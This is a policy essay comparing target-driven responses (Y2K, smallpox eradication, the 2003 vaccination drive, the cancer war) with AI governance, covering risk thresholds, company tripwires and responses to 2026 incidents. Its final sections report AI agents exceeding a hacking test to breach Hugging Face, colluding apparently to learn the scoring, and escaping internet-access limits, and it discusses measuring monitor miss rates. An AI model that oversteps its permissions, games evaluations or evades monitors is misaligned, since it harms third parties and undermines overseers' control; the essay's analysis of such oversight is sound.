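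| UN Sustainable Development Goals | 17 goals and 169 targets, mostly for 2030 | More than 230 indicators | Under way since 2015 | Changed language more than laws or budgets |

### A date nobody could move

Early programmers saved expensive computer storage by writing years with two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) reports that one insurer sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the problem.

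The Australian Treasury pointed out that Y2K, unlike most economic disturbances, had a precisely known date (The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*). Engineers could also rehearse it. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. That year the British standards body BSI published four rules for software. The software had to keep running whatever the date, calculate the same way before and after 2000, identify the century unambiguously, and treat 2000 as a leap year. Companies cited the rules in contracts, so buyers and suppliers had an agreed test of whether a machine was ready.

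The US government started slowly. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) dates the first congressional hearing to April 1996. In May 1997, 21 per cent of the "mission-critical" systems at 24 major departments and agencies were ready for 2000. The White House budget office made agencies report every quarter, and a House subcommittee gave them grades, which the Department of Energy said got senior managers' attention. In early 1998 the budget office brought the deadline for installing repaired systems forward by eight months, to March 1999. Thirteen of the 24 met it, and the earlier date left the others nine months to finish.

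By January 1997, a federal purchasing rule generally required agencies to buy only equipment that could handle the year 2000 or could be made to. That was nine months after the first hearing but nearly two years after the problem became prominent in the United States, and programmers had been discussing it since the 1980s. The response passes the twelve-month test only if we count from the hearing, which is generous. It passes the 24-month test if we count from when the problem became prominent, which is fairer. No disaster or major scare prompted the response, so it is a forecast-only case. It was also far more expensive than the bans and guidelines on ozone and genetic engineering.

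Companies had their own reasons to act. Auditors warned that they might not approve the accounts of firms that could not show their critical systems would work. Visa prepared monthly fines for banks whose equipment rejected cards expiring in 2000. Quiggin (2005) adds in *The Y2K scare* that managers who argued for waiting would gain little if they were right and might be sued if they were wrong, while managers who spent too much were unlikely to be sued.

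Each company mostly paid for its own repairs and would have suffered from its own failures, so it had little to gain by waiting for someone else to pay. In Alesina and Drazen's terms, *c* was about to rise on a known date and *D* was close to zero. This may explain why corporations and governments that routinely oppose precautions against global warming championed precautions against Y2K, as *A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) observes.

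### Whether the repairs were worth it

The federal government spent about $8.5 billion. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts total American spending at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $200 billion to $500 billion. John Koskinen, the head of the American effort, gave the lower figure on 1 January 2000 (Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999)). Thomas concedes that the high estimates are "not well evidenced".

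Very little broke on the day. The Pentagon temporarily lost the ability to process data from some intelligence satellites, and a few power and payment systems failed briefly. The most serious known failure, which took longer to notice, was in a laboratory computer system used in nine British hospitals. It got pregnant women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 women received incorrect results from tests for Down's syndrome.

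The Senate committee judged the Y2K spending necessary. Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted, because countries that did much less had no more trouble. Italy's official coordinating body, for example, first met in February 1999, and American and Australian officials expected problems in countries that had prepared so little. Quiggin would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the others if they failed, as most small businesses in effect did.

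Italy is a weaker comparison than it looks, because it did take some action. Thomas quotes figures that put its 1999 spending at about $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. Late starters also had cheaper tools. Experts had expected the cost of repairing a line of code to rise above $4 by 1998, but automation cut it to a few pennies. Quiggin replies that borrowed tools could not have saved Italy if the danger had really been in vast numbers of devices that somebody had to check one by one. This is a good argument against the fears about lifts and factory controllers, but it is less convincing for payroll and banking software, where a tool developed in one country could repair code in another.

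In early 1999 forecasters still expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machines to fail. Tests in the last quarter of the year cut the estimate to 0.001 per cent, but by then companies had spent most of the money.

The test could show whether a system was ready, but not whether getting it ready was worth the cost. Suppose checking and repairing a system costs $100,000, and an unrepaired system has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If it fails, the emergency repair costs $150,000 on top of the damage from the interruption. Repairing it in advance pays only if that damage would exceed $1.85 million. The failure of a bank's payment system would easily cause that much damage, while the failure of an office fax machine would not. But President Clinton's goal was to prevent disruption to any critical federal system, and many organisations went further and checked everything.

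After 1 January 2000, few people wanted to find out how much had been wasted. Australia's only official account of an estimated A$12 billion of spending was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

### Ten years to the last case of smallpox

Smallpox was an old and familiar disease when the WHO began its intensified campaign in January 1967. It was still infecting at least ten million people a year, mostly in poor countries, and killing about two million.

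The target alone had achieved little. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958, and the World Health Assembly adopted the goal in 1959, but for seven years governments gave the WHO very little money for it. In May 1966 the Assembly narrowly approved a budget of about $2.4 million a year. The funded programme began within eight months of that vote, but nearly eight years after governments had agreed on the objective.

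The campaign then made steady progress over a decade. Smallpox infected only humans, its rash was easy to recognise, and one dose of vaccine protected people for years. Health workers could find an outbreak, vaccinate everyone around the patient and see whether new cases appeared. A count of zero meant the same thing to the Soviet Union and the United States, which both supported the campaign during the Cold War. Rich countries also stood to save money, because they were spending heavily on vaccination and border checks against a disease they no longer had. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, caught the last natural case in October 1977, ten months after the target date.

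### Half a million volunteers who did not come forward

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers against smallpox, in case terrorists or a hostile state released the virus. Officials hoped to start in January 2003 and finish this first stage within weeks, then offer the vaccine to as many as ten million health and emergency workers. By the end of 2003 fewer than 40,000 civilians had received it, less than 8 per cent of the first target. The terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001 had made a smallpox attack seem more plausible, but they were more than a year old, and nobody had caught smallpox.

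The target was clear, but individual health workers had little reason to help reach it. The old vaccine contained a live virus, and past experience suggested that it would kill one or two people per million vaccinated for the first time, make others seriously ill, and sometimes spread to patients. Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of the people it infected. If the vaccine kills one person in a million and protects perfectly, a nurse gains from taking it in advance only if her chance of catching smallpox without it is above about 1 in 300,000, and nobody could tell her what that chance was. The vaccine also usually works if given within about three days of exposure, so she could reasonably wait for a case.

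In March 2003 doctors reported heart inflammation in some of the people vaccinated, and three died of heart attacks. Investigators did not establish that the vaccine caused the deaths, but volunteers could see a possible harm from the vaccine and none from the disease. Congress did not pass a compensation scheme until April. The Americans who took the swine flu vaccine in 1976 did not know of a serious risk at the time.

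The armed forces used the same vaccine and had vaccinated more than 450,000 people by late May 2003. Commanders could order troops to be vaccinated, and many troops were going to Iraq, where the government feared biological weapons. A numerical target was enough for an organisation that could compel its members, but not for one that depended on volunteers.

Health advisers from the Institute of Medicine urged government officials to define preparedness instead of concentrating on the number of people vaccinated. A hospital with a few vaccinated staff, a stock of vaccine and a rehearsed plan might be better prepared than one with many vaccinated staff and no plan.

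### Popular aims without one measure

President Richard Nixon asked Congress in January 1971 for an extra $100 million for cancer research and signed the National Cancer Act that December. The Act expanded the National Cancer Institute's budget and powers, so the programme was funded within twelve months, without a shock or an agreed measure of success. It is still a weak counterexample to the claim that speed needs both, because hardly anyone opposes curing cancer and the main dispute was over how independent the institute should be.

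The lack of a measure mattered afterwards because progress could mean fewer cases, fewer deaths or longer survival after diagnosis, and these can move in different directions. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever doctors do. If a scan finds the tumour at 63 rather than 67, his survival after diagnosis rises from three years to seven and he counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70.

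In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith pointed to the rising age-adjusted death rate from cancer and argued that the country was losing the war on the disease, while defenders of the National Cancer Institute pointed to better survival. By then the institute had set a goal of halving the death rate by 2000, which it missed by a wide margin. The rate peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The country could count deaths, but in 1971 nobody knew how to cure most cancers, so even a precise target would not have given researchers a method.

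The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted in 2015, have hundreds of measures and no ranking among them. The political scientist Frank Biermann and his colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies of the goals' political effects in a 2022 paper in *Nature Sustainability*. They found that governments and other organisations had changed how they talked about development, but had rarely passed new laws or shifted spending. The studies covered only the first five years or so, and slower effects may have followed. But the goals are not binding and do not settle who should pay, so a government can endorse all 17 and report on the ones it was already pursuing.

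### When the measure becomes the goal

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it to control people. Managers usually choose a measure because it correlates with what they want, but once they reward the measure, people look for the easiest way to improve it.

A clear target misdirected India's campaign against smallpox. From 1962 officials aimed to vaccinate 80 per cent of the population. Vaccinators filled their quotas with people who were easy to reach, such as schoolchildren, and vaccinated many of them repeatedly, while the disease kept spreading among those they missed. In 1973 the programme turned to searching for cases house by house. Reported cases rose sharply, partly because searchers were finding outbreaks that officials had missed. Anyone judging the new strategy by reported cases that winter would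 have abandoned it about eighteen months before India's last case, in May 1975.

Before 2000, many countries and organisations claimed to be ready because they had turned their computers' clocks back, which put off the fault without removing it. An agency can also raise its percentage of ready systems without repairing any. If 21 of its 100 critical systems are ready and it reclassifies 40 of the others as not critical, its score rises from 21 to 35 per cent. Independent checks make such tricks harder, and federal agencies used outside reviewers.

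### When a target is enough

The Year 2000 repairs are the only one of these cases in which a target came close to replacing a shock under time pressure. They had a date that no legislature could postpone, organisations that would lose money if they did nothing, and a remedy that programmers already knew. Smallpox eradication had no such date, so governments could put off paying for it for seven years even though the vaccine worked. Health workers in 2003 had a vaccine too, but most expected to lose nothing by waiting. Cancer researchers had money and public support but lacked the proven remedy that Nelson and Sarewitz's rules require.

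A deadline that politicians choose does less to speed up action than one they cannot change. In May 1998, while federal agencies were fixing their software to handle the year 2000, Clinton ordered that within five years the country should be able to protect its critical infrastructure, including its computer networks. Both tasks fell to the same government and involved many of the same computers. But nothing would break in May 2003 just because the work was unfinished, and agencies could not test network security by setting a clock forward, as they could with date software, because attackers kept changing their methods.

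The White House budget office told GAO that the Year 2000 problem had been "much simpler to address" for these reasons. GAO replied that strong central leadership would help with security too. Such leadership probably did help, but federal information security has been on GAO's list of high-risk problems since 1997.

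## Is there an agreed event or measure of success for AI risk?

The Year 2000 repairs had a fixed date and a test that showed whether a computer was ready. People who worry about artificial intelligence have no such date, and they disagree about the test. Partial substitutes include death tolls specified in state laws and danger levels that AI companies set for their own products.

Agreement is easier for some AI harms than for others. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, sorts the harms into six categories: misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic damage, security threats and psychological harm. Nearly every state has banned fake intimate images made without the consent of the person shown, and a federal law requires platforms to take them down once notified. The victim and the remedy are clear in these cases. Agreement is harder for bias in automated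 decisions, because researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. Colorado passed a law against such bias in May 2024, then delayed it until at least June 2026.

The claim that AI has no agreed objective is too broad. It is more plausible for catastrophic risk, where the fear is that AI will help someone kill large numbers of people or that its developers will lose control of it.

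### An experiment in changing minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about catastrophic AI risk and asked them to find events that would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were two specialists and nine "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The eleven concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

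In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that over eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the sceptics' median estimate of AI risk rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

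The participants also proposed questions, most of which would have answers by 2030, and estimated how much each answer would change their views. The most promising question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

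Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair of opponents on this question:

| | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned participant's estimate | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 |

Both participants thought "no" more likely, so the expected gap shrinks, but only by about 5 per cent, to 21.48 points. (A simple weighted average of the rounded figures gives about 21.7.) The gap shrinks mainly because a "no" would reassure the concerned participant, while a "yes" would widen it.

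Other sceptics would have moved more. The median sceptic's estimate would have risen from 0.1 to 1 per cent after a "yes", but they gave that answer only a 1 per cent chance. Even after this increase, the typical sceptic would have remained far below the typical concerned participant, which is a reason to doubt that a single test result would create consensus.

Deaths caused by AI would not necessarily have been a better measure of the risk. Participants considered two separate events by 2030 in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people. In a forecast that took about an hour, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk to 1.3 per cent. The median concerned participant would have raised theirs to 37 per cent in a ten-minute forecast but lowered it to 17 per cent in the longer one. With eleven people in each group, some of this may be noise. But either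 a rise or a fall would make sense, since such deaths would show that AI was dangerous and might also frighten governments into controlling it.

The groups disagreed about success too. One question was whether, by 2030, researchers would have a solution in principle to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A yes would have lowered the median concerned participant's risk estimate to 2 per cent and left the median sceptic's unchanged. The concerned group would have picked the judges, which may partly explain why the sceptics would not have moved. Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted had changed their minds.

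These findings concern an extreme outcome and a small sample chosen because its members disagreed, and they predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. In a follow-up, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly shift someone's view. The original groups' forecasts were also closer over longer periods. For a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median forecast was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent.

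People may support the same policy even if they disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high. If many sceptics agree, the harder disagreement is over a policy's downsides and whether it would work.

### When nobody knows where the line is

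The evidence about AI risk allows a wide range of estimates. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, so two people who have studied the same die can give very different estimates without either making a mistake. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is of this kind, and that giving a single probability hides it.

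This kind of uncertainty can also stop people from cooperating. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When players didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

Imagine ten players who can each pay up to 10 to help prevent a disaster that would cost every player 20. Suppose first that everyone knows a total of 50 is needed to prevent it. If each pays 5, nobody gains by holding back, because a player who did would save 5 but lose 20.

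Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each unit a player pays reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth only 0.2 to that player, so a selfish player pays nothing. If everyone does this, disaster is almost certain and each player loses 20. If everyone paid 10, they would be safe and lose only 10 each.

AI companies are in a similar position if they don't know which capability would be dangerous or what their rivals will do. A clear threshold would help even if it were slightly wrong, provided the companies all accepted it.

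### The measures on offer

| Candidate | What it measures | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | Risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's law | Originally 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, since amended to be closer to California's law | Takes effect in January 2027 |
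| Company danger levels | What a model can do in tests, by type of hazard | OpenAI has declared its top level for cyber attacks reached |
| METR's time horizon | Length of task that a model completes half the time | At or beyond the limit of METR's tests |
| Anthropic's research test | A sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress | No public announcement that it has been met |
| International red lines | Uses or behaviour that every government would forbid | No agreement |

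California's Senate Bill 53 applies to companies that build "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, the threshold for catastrophic risk is 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. In another Assembly analysis, of what appears to be an earlier version, the threshold was 100 people. United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists the capabilities the law is concerned with, including helping to make weapons of mass destruction and evading the developer's control.

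The figure of 50 people mainly defines which risks companies must write about, rather than setting a target. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers must publish safety frameworks, share their risk assessments, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. None of these duties sets a level of risk that a company must stay below. Companies generally have to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death.

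New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and gave companies 72 hours to report an incident (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says it closely tracks California's law in many respects, and the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says some key definitions now match. In 2025 Illinois legislators were considering a bill that would make companies publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). Similar wording in several states makes compliance easier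 and could be the start of an agreed standard.

Bommasani and colleagues, whom Newsom had asked for advice, call thresholds "imperfect but necessary". They recommend that lawmakers be ready to replace the measure a threshold uses, as well as adjust its value. California and New York both use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which is easy to count but measures the computation that went into a model rather than the danger it poses. California's lawmakers accepted in the findings of SB 53 that smaller developers might later pose catastrophic risks too, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

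At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Many developers have since adopted what Open Philanthropy calls "if-then commitments", which are promises to do something specific, such as improve security, if a model reaches a certain capability. People who disagree about the future can accept the same rule, because someone who thinks AI will never reach the threshold gives up nothing by promising to act if it does. But these commitments depend on reliable tests, and Open Philanthropy warns that capability tests are not on track for the role people expect them to play.

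Mengesha criticizes companies for setting their triggers internally and separately for each hazard. His example is a model that escapes its developer's computers but can't improve itself, which may not clearly meet any trigger. Companies would then be discussing what to do for the first time during the emergency.

**Task length.** METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said it could not reliably measure anything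 longer with its current tasks.

This is probably the closest thing AI policy has to an unemployment rate, since it is one number that outsiders produce and publish over time. But if a law set its threshold at a working month, or about 167 hours, regulators could not tell from METR's current tests when a model had reached it. Getting there from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. That would take about ten months at METR's January 2026 estimate of one doubling every 89 days, or more than thirteen at the rate of roughly four months that Anthropic (2026) gave in *When AI builds itself*. A long horizon also isn't a harm in itself, since a model could write software unaided for a month without endangering anyone.

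Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The worry is that AI that improves AI could advance too fast for any human oversight. This test is closer to that danger than the length of tasks AI can complete, but it is harder to apply because progress also depends on money, computing power and luck. If a laboratory doubles both its pace of progress and its computing budget in the same year, nobody can tell from those figures how much AI contributed.

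The share of work that AI does doesn't settle the question either. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. If that work took up 26 per cent of a project's time, and the steps had to be done in sequence, finishing it instantly would make the project only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half the time. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, which it acknowledged as a weakness.

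### Whether tripwires hold

A tripwire is a threshold, fixed in advance, that is meant to trigger a stated response when crossed. It is an attempt to reach agreement before a disaster, when agreement usually comes only afterwards. Two cases from 2026 show how company tripwires have worked under pressure.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha had credited the companies with "firm pre-commitments to halt", which is no longer true of Anthropic. He had also noticed an earlier loophole that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them.

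Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since a pause may make nobody safer if a less careful company takes the lead company's place. But that was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge, and the pledge was valuable only if it would hold when keeping it became expensive. In the terms of the war of attrition, a company that pauses alone bears the whole of *D*. American chemical companies accepted limits on CFCs more readily once a treaty would bind their European competitors too.

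OpenAI's tripwire did lead to action. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber attacks, and that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyber attacks, and only a small group of testers is to get the full capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

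Whether the tripwire held depends on what it was for. If the aim was to keep a dangerous capability away from the public, restricted access is a reasonable response. If it was to give governments time to prepare, two days between announcement and release gave them almost no time. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. So a company can hold a product back, but it would have been hard to predict from the published danger levels that OpenAI would release the first model and shelve the second.

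In both cases, the company that wrote the threshold also decided whether a model had crossed it and what would follow. California's law adds some outside pressure by letting the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes and justifies the changes.

Mengesha proposes a stronger arrangement, a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file dated plans for specified emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. This would not require them to agree on how likely an emergency is, but they would have to give up some of their freedom to decide later, and Mengesha expects them to resist. A registry would probably need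 the force of law.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable international limits by the end of 2026. By 7 October 2026 governments had reached no such agreement. The nearest thing was a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the United States and China, which Washington announced on 25 September, but neither is a prohibition.

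The call had a deadline and asked for limits that inspectors could verify, but it let governments choose them. Its examples ranged from autonomous weapons to AI systems that copy themselves. Signatories only had to agree that there should be limits, which is much easier than agreeing on what they should be. The ozone negotiators also started with a two-year target and no agreed cuts, but by then they were negotiating over a short list of chemicals that could be measured in tonnes.

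Agreement on a line not to cross is also weak without a binding rule. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) notes that scientists broadly agreed it was too early to edit the genes of human embryos that would become babies. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had done it anyway, and China made it a crime only afterwards. According to the commentary, AI poses its own difficulty because a system might cross a dangerous threshold before anyone with authority noticed.

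### Safety without a finish line

None of the candidates has an end state like the last case of smallpox or a landing on the Moon. A company that meets every safety standard today can release a more capable model next month, so the work never ends. The lack of an end state alone doesn't rule out a good objective, because a government can aim to keep something below a certain level, as it does with inflation or lead in drinking water.

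A more serious problem is that most of the candidate measures can be gamed once people use them as targets, as Goodhart warned. A developer could train a model with slightly less computing power than the law covers, or describe a model's ability in a way that keeps it under a threshold. Outside tests such as METR's are harder to game, but they can quickly become outdated.

The governments and companies that must act have not reached agreement either. Two American states have passed similar reporting laws, several companies have written their own rules, and no group of governments has accepted a common limit. By the standard in the first section, these measures lack an agreed objective. The parties come closest to agreeing on disclosure, which is a small burden for companies.

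Defenders of prevention point to aviation, where flying became much safer because airlines and regulators tracked accident rates, near misses and mechanical faults, even though nobody can count the crashes that didn't happen. In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents in the United States by 80 per cent within ten years. A joint team from government and industry later reported that it had cut the risk of death by 83 per cent. The goal had a number and a date but no end state. However, the commission set it after two crashes in 1996, ValuJet flight 592 and TWA flight 800, killed a total of 340 people. Aviation therefore shows that prevention can be measured, but not that people will set such a goal without a recent disaster.

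AI policy needs proxies of this kind because the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of success. If catastrophes happened at random about once every 20 years, there would be a 78 per cent chance of getting through any five years without one. If better rules made them ten times rarer, the chance would rise to about 98 per cent. Five years without a catastrophe would be the most likely result either way, so it would not show whether the rules had worked.

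Regulators could instead measure how many times AI agents exceed their permissions per million hours of use, and how long it takes a person to notice. The incident reports that California requires are a start. But the first results might mislead, because better monitoring finds more incidents, just as house-to-house searches in India found more smallpox cases.

Planting violations would be a cleaner test. If testers hid 200 forbidden actions among an AI system's ordinary work and the monitors caught 190, the miss rate would be 5 per cent, and a regulator could require 1 per cent by a given date. Because the number planted is known, better detection could only improve the score. Companies could cheat by planting obvious violations, so someone else would have to design the tests.

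Aviation regulators also know which faults tend to precede crashes, because they have investigated many crashes. AI has had no catastrophe of the kind people most fear, so only theory would link a low miss rate for monitors to a low risk of disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics give little weight to theoretical arguments about AI. Sceptics might still accept a test of whether the monitors work, since a company that sells AI agents has to know what its agents are doing whether or not the worst fears are right.

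## How fast has AI governance moved after ChatGPT and after the 2026 agent incidents?

Governments and AI companies have twice had to respond to an alarming event without an agreed measure of success. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use. On 21 July 2026, it disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and data. Neither event is known to have killed anyone or destroyed much wealth.

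ChatGPT's launch is an awkward example of an acute shock, because few people found it alarming at the time. As with Sputnik, the alarm took months to grow. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

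### The responses to ChatGPT

| Actor | Action | Date | Time from ChatGPT | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order against ChatGPT by the data protection authority | 30 March 2023 | 4 months | Yes, for about a month |
| Britain | Taskforce with £100 million | 24 April 2023 | 5 months | No |
| China | Rules for public generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | 8½ months | Yes |
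| United States | President Biden's executive order | 30 October 2023 | 11 months | From early 2024, until revoked in January 2025 |
| 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 11 months | No |
| European Union | First bans under the AI Act | 2 February 2025 | 26 months | Yes |

Britain's taskforce counts as fast action because it was a funded programme. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of it in June 2023, and that November it became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. It had no power over companies, which voluntarily let it test their models, so nobody had much reason to oppose it. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on the most advanced models.

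At the Bletchley summit, the United States, China and others signed a declaration accepting that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The list of signatories was unusual, but the declaration does not count as action because it set no limits and committed no money.

Biden's executive order bound federal agencies immediately. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ computing operations. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose that requirement, so companies became subject to it about fourteen months after ChatGPT's release, past the twelve-month mark. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. Legislators in California and New York later adopted its computing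 threshold.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of large general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn. Negotiators reached a deal in December. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but none of its rules applied until the first bans took effect six months later, and the duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The Act passes only the 36-month test. ChatGPT changed what the law covers and may have delayed it by giving governments something new to disagree about. The rules for high-risk uses now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

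Only China put lasting rules on companies within twelve months of ChatGPT's release, and it had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The new rules dealt largely with what chatbots may tell the public. They are a weak counterexample to the strong form of the claim, because Chinese companies can do little to resist their government. Italy's regulator acted sooner, under existing European privacy law, and OpenAI restored ChatGPT there in late April after making changes.

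### What happened in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking part in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR described the episode in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face reported a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents five days later.

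More disclosures followed, including one on 30 July in which Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Research on focusing events suggests that policy is more likely to change after repeated failures of the same kind, so the summer of 2026 should have been a favourable time for new rules.

The table counts from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

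| Actor | Response | Date | Days | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act introduced | 23 July | 2 | Neither passed |
| OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training announced | 18 August | 28 | Over, but a wider pause followed in September |
| House of Representatives | Stop Rogue AI Act introduced | 3 September | 44 | Not passed |
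| California | Two laws on outside checks of AI | By 9 September | 50 | Enacted, with dates in 2028 and 2029 |
| United States and China | Incident channel and dialogue announced | 25 September | 66 | No agreed limits |
| White House | Accord with six companies | 29 September | 70 | Voluntary |
| White House | Super Intelligence Force starts work | 16 October | 87 | Report due around February 2027 |

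### Companies paused first

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for models it was preparing to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

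On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, but in both accounts OpenAI was responding to what agents had done. Within days, OpenAI was reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

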